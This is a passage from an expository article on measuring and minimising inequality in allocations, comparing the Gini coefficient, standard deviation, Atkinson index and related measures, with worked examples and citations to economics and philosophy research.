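|---|---|---|---|
| Use one account each | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Larger holder uses two equal accounts | (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Larger holder uses four equal accounts | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0 | 0 |
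| Smaller holder uses two equal accounts | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Either holder opens an empty account | (0, 0.2, 0.8) | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Merging distorts the figures too. If a hundred people have equal shares and 60 of them keep their holdings with one exchange, the list has 40 accounts with 0.01 each and one with 0.60. Its Gini coefficient is 0.58, although the true figure is 0.

Changing the divisor doesn't help, since five equal accounts score 0 on either version of the Gini coefficient. No other formula based only on account sizes can solve the problem either. Both (0.2, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5) can be split into ten accounts of 0.1, so a measure unaffected by splitting would have to give them the same value. By the same argument, it would have to give every allocation the same value. Distinguishing these cases requires information about who owns the accounts.

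Ray used a fanciful example of this to argue against the n(n − 1) version. Two people make up a society, and one of them has everything. If they suddenly become able to clone themselves, far more unequal allocations become possible, so the original allocation no longer counts as the maximum, even though nothing about it has changed. When accounts are free, people can routinely do the equivalent by opening more of them, and there is no natural number of recipients to set the maximum.

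The danger for a designer is greatest when the rule tries to equalise allocations. Dividing 10 units equally is strategy-proof if the list of people is given. But if the rule gives each account the same amount, someone with four accounts gets 8 units and an honest person with one account gets 2. The Gini coefficient measured across accounts is 0, but across people it is 0.30. An equal split among accounts therefore rewards anyone who opens more of them, so a token sale to anonymous buyers has to check identities or make extra accounts costly.

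### When the recipients are only a sample

A designer who has the complete list can compute G exactly. But when a small list is used to estimate inequality in a larger group, such as a pilot group for all future applicants, the self-pairs bias the estimate. In a random sample of n, the expected average gap over all n² pairs is only (n − 1)/n times the average gap in the population. Dividing the sum of the gaps by n(n − 1) instead of n² removes exactly this shortfall.

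Deltas (2003), in *The Small-Sample Bias of the Gini Coefficient*, warned that the bias had misled economists about trends in industrial concentration. If firm sizes follow an exponential distribution, the true coefficient is 0.5, but G averages 0.49 in an industry with 50 firms and 0.40 in one with five. An industry that shrank from 50 firms to five would therefore seem to have become more equal, even if the process that determines firm size had not changed. This is a bias only when G is used to study that process, and G needs no correction as a measure of how unequal the five remaining firms are.

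Dividing by n(n − 1) doesn't always remove the whole bias, because the formula also divides by the sample mean, which varies from sample to sample, and the average of a ratio is not usually the ratio of the averages. It does remove the bias for gamma distributions, a family of skewed distributions that includes the exponential. If amounts are independent draws from one gamma distribution, their shares of the total are statistically independent of the total. The n(n − 1) version depends only on shares, so the average of the estimate times the total equals the product of their averages, which makes the estimate right on average for every sample size. Baydil and colleagues proved this in 2025, and *Bias analysis of a linear order-statistic inequality index estimator* (2026) extends it to a wider class of rank-based measures.

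The same independence shows that the CV does worse. For exponential amounts, the squared sample CV (with n − 1 as the variance's divisor) averages n/(n + 1) instead of the true value of 1, so with ten recipients it is about 9 per cent too low on average.

The n(n − 1) version can still be biased outside the gamma family. Vila and Saulo (2025), in *Bias in Gini coefficient estimation for gamma mixture populations*, showed this for populations made up of several gamma-distributed classes, such as low, middle and high earners. With heavy tails, the estimate is too low on average because a few enormous amounts account for much of the inequality and a small sample usually doesn't include them. Muñoz, Moya-Fernández and Álvarez-Verdejo (2023), in *Exploring and correcting the bias in the estimation of the Gini measure*, simulated samples of 50 from distributions that economists use for incomes.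 The bias was negligible for the gamma and Weibull distributions, but the estimates were as much as 25 per cent too low for heavy-tailed distributions with high inequality.

De la Peña, Yao and Zou (2025), in *A Scalable Formula for the Moments of a Family of Self-Normalized Statistics*, found a way to calculate the bias exactly. They replace division by the total S with the identity

1/S = ∫ e^(−λS) dλ, with λ running from 0 to infinity.

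The exponential of a sum is a product with one factor per recipient, so an integral over all n amounts reduces to a triple integral for any n. An estimate can be corrected by fitting a distribution to the data, calculating the bias it implies, and subtracting that bias. In tests on the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with 20 and 50 observations, this removed much of the bias. Calculating the Gini coefficient directly from the fitted distribution worked about as well when the distribution was fitted by maximum likelihood.

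Both methods require knowing which family the distribution belongs to, which is hard to tell from a small sample. Muñoz and colleagues instead propose corrections that resample the data, by bootstrap or jackknife, and a simulation-based test for when to apply them. Removing bias may not bring a single estimate much closer to the truth. In a later paper on counts that follow Poisson and geometric distributions, Vila and Saulo simulated samples of 25 to 100 and found that their correction reduced the average error, but the root mean squared error, which also reflects the scatter of the estimates, stayed about the same.

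## What differences between allocations do the measures miss?

Very different allocations can get the same score, even when the list of recipients is complete and the calculation is exact. Suppose ten people divide 100 units. If nine people have 11 units each and the tenth has 1, one person has far less than the others. If nine have 9 each and the tenth has 19, one person has about twice as much as the others. Both allocations have a Gini coefficient of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 3 units.

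### Mirror images

Each amount in the second allocation is 20 minus an amount in the first. This reverses the order of the recipients but preserves the gap between any two of them. The mean stays at 10 because 20 is twice the mean. Both measures depend only on the gaps and the mean, so replacing every xi with 2μ − xi never changes them. The Lorenz curves are mirror images. The first lies 0.09 below the diagonal at the poorest tenth, and the second lies the same distance below it at the poorest nine tenths.

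Giving large gaps more or less weight doesn't help a measure distinguish an allocation from its mirror image. Chakravarty, Chattopadhyay and D'Ambrosio (2015), in *On a Family of Achievement and Shortfall Inequality Indices*, studied measures that raise every gap to a power r, average the results and take the r-th root. With r = 1 this is the average gap, with r = 2 it is √2 times the standard deviation, and as r grows it approaches the largest gap. All of these measures give mirror images the same score, as do the higher-order Gini indices of Han and colleagues.

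The symmetry can be useful when amounts have an upper limit. If nobody can receive more than 20 units, the second list shows how far each person in the first falls short of the limit. *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables* (Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky, 2025) gives the example of vaccination, where one can report the percentage of children who are vaccinated or the percentage who are not. Many people would want inequality between countries to come out the same either way. The standard deviation of amounts does, but the Gini coefficient usually doesn't, because the mean changes. Vaccination rates of 80 and 90 per cent give a Gini coefficient of 0.029, while the matching unvaccinated rates of 20 and 10 per cent give 0.167.

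A measure that gives the same answer for benefits and burdens cannot favour the worst-off, because they have the lowest numbers in a list of benefits but the highest in a list of burdens, such as travel times. In *On the Consistent Measurement of Attainment and Shortfall Inequality*, Lambert and Zheng (2010) proved a result of this kind for measures that, like the variance, average some function of each person's distance from the mean. Such a measure ranks attainments and shortfalls consistently only if the function treats equal distances above and below the mean alike, and it then cannot give more weight to transfers among the poor.

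### Measures that favour the bottom

Atkinson's index differs between the two allocations. It is the fraction of the total that people could give up without lowering overall welfare if they shared the rest equally. If each person's welfare is the logarithm of the amount they receive, the index is 1 minus the geometric mean divided by the ordinary mean. The geometric mean is 8.65 in the allocation with one very poor person and 9.70 in the one with a rich person, so the index is 0.135 for the first and 0.030 for the second. The mean log deviation, which is the logarithm of the mean minus the mean of the logarithms, is similar, at 0.144 for the first and 0.031 for the second.

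As *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) points out, the Gini coefficient has a similar interpretation, but its welfare function weights incomes by rank. The equally shared amount is μ(1 − G), which is 9.1 units for both allocations. In Atkinson's welfare function, only the ratios between incomes matter, so a fall from 11 units to 1 is much worse than a fall from 19 to 9.

The general form of Atkinson's index has a parameter, ε, that sets how much weight the poor get:

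A(ε) = 1 − (average of (xi/μ)^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)).

The logarithmic version is the limit as ε approaches 1. A forum post, *utilitarian inequality metrics*, recommends this version and criticises the Gini coefficient using imaginary countries that all score about 0.1 on it. Four of them appear here with their other scores.

| Incomes | Gini coefficient | CV | Atkinson index (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
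| About 11% of people have a tenth of what everyone else has | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 10% have nothing and the rest are equal | 0.10 | 0.33 | 1 |
| About 1% have ten times what everyone else has | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Half have 1.5 times what the other half have | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

According to the post, the Gini coefficient barely distinguishes a low income from none at all. The first two rows show this, and the coefficient of variation (CV) does little better. But the recommended index is too sensitive to this difference. If anyone has nothing, the geometric mean is zero and the index gives the worst possible score, however well everyone else does. This makes ε = 1 unsuitable for many allocations of indivisible goods, where some people have to go without. With ε = 0.5, the first two countries score 0.05 and 0.10, which seems more reasonable.

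### Deprivation and concentrated power

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, argues in *Against overuse of the Gini coefficient* that the coefficient combines two separate problems. In one imaginary society, half the members share everything equally and the others have nothing. In the other, one member has half of everything and the rest share the remainder equally. With 100 members, the figures are:

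| Measure | Half share everything | One member has half |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Standard deviation of shares | 0.010 | 0.049 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.020 | 0.253 |
| Fewest members who together hold more than half | 26 | 2 |
| Atkinson index (ε = 1) | 1 | 0.47 |

The main problem in the first society is that 50 people have nothing to live on. In the second, everyone has about half the mean or more, but one member could dominate any vote weighted by holdings. Buterin would measure deprivation with a logarithmic index, and concentration of power with the Herfindahl index or the number of members needed for a majority. Across countries, the correlation between the income shares of the poorest 20 per cent and the richest 1 per cent is −0.62, so neither share is a good substitute for the other.

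The standard deviation does distinguish the two societies, but it is higher for the one with more concentrated holdings. A designer who minimised it would therefore choose the society where half the members have nothing, much as in the earlier four-recipient example. Separate measures of deprivation and concentration seem better when both matter, although even the Herfindahl index is a crude guide to power because, as Buterin notes, a lot depends on whether the large holders can collude.

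Differences in how much people want something can also look like inequality. Someone with only $15 in ordinary money is poor, but someone with $15 in a cryptocurrency may just have opened an account for fun. Similarly, if staff can use a shared computer as much as they like, and nine people use it for 1 hour while one uses it for 11, the Gini coefficient is 0.45 even though everyone got all the time they wanted. One has to know what people wanted or what else they have to tell whether the figure reflects a problem.

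### A few enormous amounts

If a tiny group holds a share S of the total and the Gini coefficient among everyone else is G*, the overall coefficient is approximately

G ≈ S + (1 − S)G*.

The group therefore adds S(1 − G*), which is never more than its share. *utilitarian inequality metrics* puts the income of someone like Elon Musk or Jeff Bezos at $10 billion to $100 billion, less than 0.4 per cent of all American income, so each such person adds less than 0.004 to the country's Gini coefficient. The CV is far more sensitive to such incomes. If one person in a million has 0.4 per cent of the total and the others share the rest equally, the Gini coefficient is 0.004 but the CV is 4.

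Inoua (2021), in *Beware the Gini Index! A New Inequality Measure*, makes the same point with probability distributions. In a Pareto distribution, the fraction of people with more than x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest amount. The lower the exponent α, the more common very large amounts are. The Gini coefficient is 1/(2α − 1) when α is above 1, so it is 0.5 when α = 1.5. It is also 0.5 for every exponential distribution, in which large amounts are much rarer. The formulas for the two Lorenz curves show how different the distributions are:

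| | Pareto, α = 1.5 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the poorest half | 20.6% | 15.3% |
| Share of the richest 1% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| Share of the richest 0.1% | 10.0% | 0.8% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CV | infinite | 1 |

Any actual list of amounts has a finite variance, but the distribution it is drawn from may have an infinite one. In that case, the CV tends to keep growing as more people are drawn, because occasionally someone has an enormous amount. Statisticians often prefer measures that react little to extreme values, since these may be errors in the data. Inoua replies that in a heavy-tailed distribution the extremes are real and make up much of the total, so a measure that reacts little to them summarizes the distribution poorly.

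Inoua proposes dividing the variance by the average squared amount, which gives an index between 0 and 1 that equals CV²/(1 + CV²). The index is 0.5 for an exponential distribution and approaches 1 in large samples from a Pareto distribution with α below 2. Because it increases with the CV, it ranks any two allocations in the same order as the CV does. It also gives the allocations in the opening example the same score, 0.083.

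Under heavy tails, sample estimates of the Gini coefficient tend to be too low and improve very slowly as the sample grows. In *Gini estimation under infinite variance*, Fontanari, Taleb and Cirillo (2017) simulated a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, whose true coefficient is 0.833. Samples of 1,000 gave 0.711 on average, and even samples of 10 million gave only 0.802.

Real wealth data show the same pattern. Han and colleagues found that China, India and Germany have had similar Gini coefficients for household wealth since about 2010, but the richest tenth hold a larger share in China than in the other two. The top 1 per cent and top 10 per cent have held larger shares in India than in Germany since 2004, yet Germany has the slightly higher Gini coefficient. Brazil's coefficient is clearly below that of the United States, although the two countries' top shares are close.

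### The case for the Gini coefficient

The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton also criticised the coefficient for showing little about gaps at the top, and argued that no single statistic can describe a whole distribution. Francisco Ferreira replied in the World Bank's *In defense of the Gini Coefficient* that both points are right, but that the popular alternatives are often worse because they can violate the transfer principle.

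One such alternative is a ratio of percentiles. DeLong (2025), in *Understanding Inequality*, prefers these ratios because people see them often enough to remember what they mean, and quotes an example from Paul Krugman. In 1950, an American family at the 95th percentile earned 2.43 times as much as the median family, and by 2023 it earned 3.54 times as much. That change is much easier to grasp than a change in the Gini coefficient. But if someone at the 5th percentile gives money to someone at the 10th, the ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th falls, so inequality seems to have fallen even though a poorer person has given to a richer one.

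Ferreira objects less strongly to top shares, which never move in the wrong direction but can stay the same when inequality changes. If the bottom 90 per cent all gave money to people between the 90th and 95th percentiles, the share of the top 1 per cent would not change. The variance of logarithms can move in the wrong direction, but the mean log deviation, a different measure, always obeys the transfer principle.

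Ferreira shows that the Gini coefficient is reliable when one Lorenz curve lies above another, but this does not help with the pairs of allocations in this section, because their curves cross. Two different Lorenz curves with the same Gini coefficient always cross, since otherwise the higher one would have the lower coefficient. Ferreira advises plotting the curves and computing several indices, which would reveal the differences in all of these pairs. A designer who has to minimise one number cannot follow that advice, and so has to decide in advance whether the bottom or the top of the distribution matters more.

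### Debts and totals near zero

Negative amounts, which can arise when partners divide profits and losses, can raise the Gini coefficient and the CV above their usual limits. For example, the allocation (−1, 0, 4) has a mean of 1, a Gini coefficient of 10/9 (about 1.11) and a CV of 2.16.

The Gini coefficient rises sharply as the mean approaches zero. Taking 0.9 from everyone gives (−1.9, −0.9, 3.1), which has the same gaps but a mean of 0.1 and a Gini coefficient of 11.1. Taking another 0.1 from everyone makes the mean zero and the coefficient undefined. If the mean falls below zero, the coefficient is negative. The standard deviation of amounts stays at 2.16 throughout.

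Inoua suggests dividing by the average absolute value instead of the mean, which keeps the coefficient between 0 and 1 and makes it 0.67 for (−1, 0, 4). A serious drawback is that a transfer that reduces a debt also reduces the divisor, which can raise the coefficient. If three people have −2, 1 and 8, and the second gives 1 unit to the first, they end up with (−1, 0, 8). This is a Pigou-Dalton transfer, but the corrected coefficient rises from 0.61 to 0.67. When debts are possible, it is safer to use the standard deviation of amounts or the average gap, without dividing by anything that depends on the amounts.

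### Needs, claims and who gets what

Both measures satisfy anonymity, meaning that they ignore who receives each amount. This prevents favouritism, but it also means they can't account for needs, claims or effort. If two patients need 10 and 30 milligrams of a drug, giving each what they need produces a Gini coefficient of 0.25. Giving both 20 milligrams lowers the coefficient to 0 but overdoses one patient and undertreats the other.

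One way to account for differences in need is to divide each person's amount by the amount they need and compute the measure from the results. If two patients each get the dose they need, both have a ratio of 1 and inequality is zero. The same method works for pay per hour worked or repayment per dollar owed. But someone has to choose what to divide by. If one person needs three times as much food as another but has worked a third as many hours, no way of sharing the food equalises both food per unit of need and food per hour worked.

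Because the measures are anonymous, they also miss who gets the most and who gets the least. Suppose a clinic has 10 hours of care for four people. It could give them 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours in order from poorest to richest, or 4, 3, 2 and 1. The Gini coefficient is 0.25 either way. Health economists often use a concentration index instead, which ranks people by wealth or social position rather than by the amount they receive. The clinic's concentration index is 0.25 when the richest person gets the most care and −0.25 when the poorest does. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India*, for example, ranks people by their household's monthly spending per person.

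This index is zero if the four people get 2, 4, 1 and 3 hours, from poorest to richest, because the inequality is unrelated to wealth. It can also depend on how the outcome is described. *When the technical is also normative* gives an example in which the index is 0.095 for health but −0.152 for ill-health in the same population. The index also doesn't account for needs, so an allocation with an index of zero may be unfair if the poorest people are also the sickest.

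When an allocation is repeated, measuring each round separately also misses whether the same people get the larger shares every time. Suppose two colleagues split 4 hours of computer time each week, 1 hour for one and 3 for the other. If they swap shares every week, each has had 4 hours after two weeks. If they never swap, one has had 2 hours and the other 6. The Gini coefficient for each week is 0.25 in both cases, but for the two-week totals it is 0 if they swap and 0.25 if they don't.

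## Why would a designer want to minimise inequality in an allocation?

Neither the Gini coefficient nor the standard deviation accounts for recipients' needs or claims, so minimising either one makes sense only if the designer knows of no relevant differences between the recipients, or if an even allocation serves some other aim. Designers can have several reasons of these kinds, but the reasons don't all support the same measure.

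### No known difference in claims

Suppose four people deserve 1, 2, 3 and 4 of 10 units, but the designer has no idea who deserves which amount. *Presumption of Equality as a Requirement of Fairness* (Rabinowicz, 2011) treats unfairness as the distance between what people get and what they deserve. One way to measure this distance is to add up the gaps between what each person gets and deserves. If everyone gets 2.5 units, the gaps are 0.5 for two people and 1.5 for the other two, which sum to 4 no matter who deserves what. If the designer hands out 1, 2, 3 and 4 units at random, the gaps sum to 5 on average and to 8 in the worst case.

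Rabinowicz shows that equal division of a divisible good minimises both the expected and the worst possible unfairness under a family of distances that includes this one and ordinary straight-line distance. The argument requires only that the evidence favours nobody. People's claims can be unequal, as they are in the example.

If we square the errors before adding them up, the argument leads directly to the variance. Each person is equally likely to have any of the n claims, whose mean is μ, so the expected squared error for someone who gets xi is (xi − μ)² plus the variance of the claims. Summing over everyone gives

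expected unfairness = n × (variance of amounts + variance of claims).

Because the designer cannot change the claims, they should minimise the variance of the amounts, even when exact equality is impossible. If the errors are not squared, the argument doesn't support any particular measure. In the example, (2, 2, 3, 3) has the same expected total error as equal division, 4, although the Gini coefficient and the standard deviation both rank it as less equal.

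Equal division is no longer best when there is evidence that someone probably deserves more. When errors are squared, the best allocation gives each person the average of the claims they might have, and these averages are equal only if the evidence is the same for everyone. *On the presumption of equality* therefore limits the case for equal division to decisions that cannot wait for better information, either about the people or about the right criterion for judging them.

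The argument can also fail when goods are indivisible. Rabinowicz imagines two deserving candidates and two scholarships, one better than the other. The only way to treat them equally is to give neither a scholarship, which is further from what they deserve than giving the better scholarship to the wrong person. The obvious thing to do is toss a coin, which gives them equal chances, but Rabinowicz doesn't count this as equal treatment because the outcome is still unequal.

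A designer may also want to minimise inequality because they do not know who would benefit most. The economist Abba Lerner studied this problem in the 1940s, and *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity* (Stewart, 2021) presents Amartya Sen's general version of Lerner's theorem. In this version, equal division maximises expected welfare if the total is fixed, each extra unit benefits a person no more than the last, and every matching of people to utility functions is equally likely.

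For example, suppose one of two people gets utility √x from x units and the other gets 2√x. A designer who knew which was which would split 10 units 2:8, for a total utility of 7.07. If the designer doesn't know and guesses wrong, the total is only 5.66, so a random guess averages 6.36. Equal division gives 6.71 either way.

Critics such as the economist Ian Little objected that ignorance doesn't entitle anyone to treat the matchings as equally likely. Equal division also has the best worst case, as in this example, and that argument requires no probabilities. In a third approach, Stewart represents ignorance by the set of all possible probabilities. Equal division usually remains acceptable, but some of the decision rules also accept allocations that seem very unjust. Lerner's theorem is therefore a fairly good argument for equal division, but it doesn't support a particular measure of inequality,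 because the loss from departing from equality depends on the utility functions.

### Choice behind a veil of ignorance

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both proposed judging a distribution by asking whether someone would choose it without knowing their place in it. Behind this "veil of ignorance", the allocation (1, 2, 3, 4) is a lottery with a one-in-four chance of each amount, so inequality between recipients becomes risk for the chooser. *On measuring welfare 'behind a veil of ignorance'* (2012) points out that trading average income against inequality then resembles trading expected gains against risk.

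Harsanyi's chooser maximises expected utility, which here is the average utility of the recipients. Suppose the utility of x units is x − x²/(2b), where b is a constant. Since the average of x² is μ² plus the variance,

average utility = μ − (μ² + variance)/(2b).

With a fixed mean, maximising average utility is the same as minimising the variance, whatever the value of b. For the allocation (1, 2, 3, 4) and b = 10, average utility is 2.125, and dividing the total equally raises it to 2.1875.

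This utility function has two odd properties, however. It peaks at b, so with b = 10 a person with 12 units is worse off than one with 10. To avoid this, b must be at least as large as the most a recipient could get. Even below the peak, the function implies that people become more averse to a given risk as they get richer. With b = 10, someone with 2 units would give up about 0.06 units to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses 1 unit, while someone with 8 would give up about 0.24. One would expect the richer person to mind the risk less.

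No utility function leads to the Gini coefficient in this way. The effect of a small transfer on average utility depends only on the two people's amounts, while its effect on G also depends on how many people rank between them. But there is another way to read G as a lottery. The smaller of two amounts is their average minus half the gap between them:

min(a, b) = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2.

If we draw two recipients at random with replacement, their amounts have an expected average of μ and an expected gap of 2Gμ, so the expected smaller amount is μ − Gμ = μ(1 − G). In the running example, the smaller amount is 1 in seven of the 16 ordered pairs, 2 in five, 3 in three and 4 in one. Its average is 30/16 = 1.875, which equals 2.5 × 0.75. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* calls μ(1 − G) the Sen mean, after Sen, who proposed it as a measure of welfare in the 1970s.

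Someone who had to draw two places and accept the worse one would choose the allocation with the highest μ(1 − G), where μ is the mean and G is the Gini coefficient. For a fixed mean, this is the allocation with the lowest Gini coefficient. People get only one place, so the chooser needs some other reason to be this cautious. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) argues that a rational person may give a benefit less weight than its probability if it arrives only in the better outcomes. A function r(p) represents the person's attitude to risk, and gives the weight on a benefit that arrives only in the best fraction p of outcomes.

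With r(p) = p², which Buchak uses as an example, the first unit in (1, 2, 3, 4) goes to everyone and has a weight of 1. The second unit goes to the top three quarters and has a weight of 0.5625. The third and fourth have weights of 0.25 and 0.0625. These add up to 1.875, the Sen mean again. Other attitudes to risk give other values:

| Attitude to risk | Value of (1, 2, 3, 4) | Value of (1.5, 1.5, 2, 5) |
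|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p (only the average matters) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| r(p) = p² (Gini coefficient) | 1.875 | 1.813 |
| r(p) = p³ | 1.563 | 1.609 |
| Only the worst outcome matters | 1 | 1.5 |

The last row is the rule Rawls favoured. The row above it is from Donaldson and Weymark's family of indices, in which r(p) = p^δ. A chooser with r(p) = p² prefers the first allocation, and a slightly more cautious chooser prefers the second.

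Buchak thinks that reasonable people differ in how cautious they are, and that someone choosing for everybody should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. This supports giving more weight to worse-off people, but it doesn't support the exact weights in the Gini coefficient. The argument concerns how well off people are, which may differ from what they receive in one allocation.

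Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that the view goes wrong when the outcome of a policy is uncertain. Two people, Cat and Dan, face a coin toss. Under policy C, both have a welfare of 32 on heads, and Cat has 56 and Dan 24 on tails. Under policy D, Cat has 32 and Dan 28 on heads, and Cat has 60 and Dan 32 on tails. The Gini weights for two people are 3/4 for the worse off and 1/4 for the better off, so C is worth 32 either way, while D is worth 29 on heads and 39 on tails. If the designer is equally cautious about the coin toss, giving the worse result a weight of 3/4, D is worth 31.5 and the designer prefers C. But Cat and Dan both prefer D if they evaluate their own prospects with the same caution.

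Nebel concludes that this undermines Buchak's argument, because someone behind the veil knows they will be either Cat or Dan. The objection seems strong for policies with uncertain results, but it matters less to a designer who knows what each recipient will get.

### Recipients who dislike inequality

Sen also interpreted the Gini coefficient without using a lottery. In this interpretation, whenever two people compare incomes, the one with less feels "depression" in proportion to the gap. For incomes (1, 2, 3, 4), the gaps between all pairs sum to 10. Dividing by the number of people gives a total depression of 2.5, and dividing that by the total income of 10 gives G = 0.25. Sen's welfare measure, μ(1 − G), is therefore total income minus total depression, divided by the number of people.

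Stark (2025), in *On a Transformation of the Gini Coefficient*, objects that this measure always rises when the richest person gets more. If the richest of the four goes from 4 units to 5, total income rises by 1 and total stress rises by only 0.75, because each of the other three is 1 unit further behind and we divide by four. Stark wants the balance between the two to depend on how much the people concerned mind being behind. One version of the correction is

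welfare = (1 − w) × total income − w × total stress,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Sen's measure corresponds to w = 0.5. With n people, an extra unit for the richest lowers welfare when w is more than n/(2n − 1), or 0.571 for four people. With w = 0.6, the richest person's extra unit reduces welfare from 2.5 to 2.45.

Stark suggests estimating w by asking people in a survey how much the poorer person would have to gain to make up for a gain by the richer one. The adjustable weight is useful, but calling it a correction assumes that Sen's measure had a fault. Many people would think it right to count a gain for one person as an improvement when nobody else loses.

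The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model in 1999 in which people dislike being ahead as well as being behind. Person i's utility is

Vi = xi − α/(n − 1) × (sum of gaps to richer people) − β/(n − 1) × (sum of gaps to poorer people),

where α is the weight on being behind and β is the weight on being ahead. Schmidt and Wichardt (2018), in *Inequity Aversion, Welfare Measurement and the Gini Index*, add up these utilities. Each pair's gap appears once with the weight α, for the poorer person, and once with the weight β, for the richer one. The gaps between all the pairs sum to n²μG, so total utility is

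nμ − (α + β)/(n − 1) × n²μG.

Dividing by n gives

average welfare = μ[1 − (α + β) × n/(n − 1) × G].

For (1, 2, 3, 4) with α = 0.8 and β = 0.4, this is 2.5 × (1 − 1.2 × 0.333) = 1.5. Multiplying G by n/(n − 1) excludes self-pairs, which makes sense here because nobody envies themselves. With many recipients the factor is close to 1, and Schmidt and Wichardt drop it.

This is probably the most direct argument for minimising the Gini coefficient, because doing so maximises the sum of utilities when the total and the number of recipients are fixed. It also connects with the argument from the veil. *A preference foundation for Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion* (Rohde, 2010) shows that Fehr and Schmidt's function is a special case of rank-dependent utility, a type of decision theory that also includes Buchak's.

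The derivation assumes that everyone has the same α and β. Schmidt and Wichardt justify this with Harsanyi's idea that people's preferences converge behind the veil, but the recipients of an actual allocation are not behind one. If people's weights differ, the gap between two people is weighted by the poorer one's α plus the richer one's β, so total utility depends on which of them is richer. Suppose Ann has α = 1 and β = 0, and Bob doesn't care about inequality at all. If Ann has 4 units and Bob has 6, their utilities sum to 8. If they swap, the sum is 10, although the Gini coefficient is the same.

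Even the transfer principle can fail. Suppose five people have 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5 units, and only the person with 3 minds inequality, with α = β = 0.5. If the richest person gives this person 1 unit, the Gini coefficient and the standard deviation both fall. But the recipient's discomfort rises from 1 to 1.125 because the three poorest people are now further behind, so the sum of utilities falls.

If discomfort grew with the square of each gap, adding it up across recipients would produce the variance instead of the Gini coefficient. Schmidt and Wichardt warn that Fehr and Schmidt chose their formula to explain individual behaviour, not to be added up. A designer who relies on this argument should also check that recipients can see what others get, since people can't mind a gap they don't know about.

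### Limits on concentrated power

When shares carry votes or market power, the designer may care more about whether one recipient can dominate the rest than about who is poor. The standard deviation of shares suits this purpose better than the Gini coefficient because it reacts more strongly to a single very large share.

The standard deviation doesn't show whether one person's share is large enough to give them control. It is lower for (0.16, 0.16, 0.16, 0.52) than for (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), although only the first gives one person a majority. A designer who wants to prevent control by a single person can do so directly by capping each person's share.

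*Equitable Auctions* (Finster, Loiseau and colleagues, 2024) gives a related reason to divide the surplus from an auction evenly among the winning firms. A firm's surplus is what the item is worth to it minus what it pays. When firms can't easily borrow, this surplus affects whether they survive and compete later. If each extra unit of capital improves a firm's chance of survival by less than the one before, an even division keeps more firms in the market on average. This argument doesn't favour either the Gini coefficient or the standard deviation, because the best measure depends on how survival varies with capital.

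### Choosing among equally efficient allocations

Auctions also show that a designer can sometimes reduce inequality without sacrificing efficiency or expected revenue. Suppose three bidders each want one of two identical items, and their values, drawn at random between 0 and 1, are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. In a uniform-price auction, both winners pay the highest losing bid, 0.4, so their surpluses are 0.40 and 0.20. In a pay-as-bid auction, the winners pay their own bids, which in equilibrium are about 0.31 and 0.26, leaving surpluses of 0.49 and 0.34. The same bidders win in both formats, and the seller's revenue is the same on average across all possible values, but the gap between the winners' surpluses falls from 0.20 to 0.15 under pay-as-bid.

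Finster and colleagues call one auction more equitable than another if the gap in surplus between any two winners is never larger and is sometimes smaller. The average gap and the variance of surplus are then both lower, so the designer doesn't have to choose between the two measures. Finster and colleagues find that pay-as-bid pricing is more equitable than uniform pricing when each bidder's value is independent of the others' and follows a regular distribution, such as the uniform or the exponential. When the item is worth the same to everyone, as with an asset that all the bidders would resell, uniform pricing gives the winners equal surpluses.

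A designer who uses inequality to break ties needs only a weak reason to prefer evenness. A designer can also minimise inequality subject to other constraints. Dutta and Ray, for example, treat equality as a social ethic limited by people's private interests. Suppose three people can produce 9 units together, and two of them could produce 8 without the third. An equal division gives those two only 6 between them, so they would leave. The most equal division that keeps them gives them 4 each and the third person 1.

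### Weighting people by need instead

Market designers have developed a rival approach that does not aim for equal amounts. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, dates the field's interest in distribution to 2021. In *Inequality and Market Design* (2024), Dworczak gives each person a welfare weight, which is the social value of giving that person a dollar and is higher for people who are poor, ill or otherwise disadvantaged. The designer multiplies each person's surplus by their weight, adds up the results, and maximises this total plus the value of any revenue.

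The designer can't observe the weights, and people wouldn't report them truthfully if they gained by exaggerating. But the designer can estimate the weights from what people are willing to pay, since poorer people can usually pay less for things they need, such as housing. Suppose willingness to pay, r, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, people with a given r have an average weight of 1.5 − r, and each house costs 0.28 to build. If all the weights were equal, the best price would be the cost, 0.28. With average weights of 1.5 − r, Dworczak's formula gives a price of 0.40, with the profit shared equally among everyone. The higher price raises weighted welfare because it moves money from buyers, whose average weight is 0.8, to the whole population, whose average weight is 1.

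The Gini coefficient of houses rises from 0.28 to 0.40, because 40 per cent of people now go without a house instead of 28 per cent. A designer who minimised inequality in houses would therefore reject a policy meant to help the poor. Dworczak also finds that, if the average weight at some level of willingness to pay is more than twice the overall average, adding a cheaper option that offers only a chance of getting a house can be best. Whether it is best depends on the cost of supplying houses, and willingness to pay has to reflect poverty more than taste.

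The people who most need help may demand more or less of a good than others do. *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution* (Kang and Watt, 2026) contrasts housing assistance, where the people with the highest priority tend to demand less, with disability care, where they tend to demand more. Equal amounts of disability care would leave the people who need most with too little. Kang and Watt also study what happens when recipients can buy more of the good privately, so that equal allocations can still lead to unequal final amounts. In the housing case, people with higher demand can take the subsidised amount and top it up, which shifts help away from those with the highest priority.

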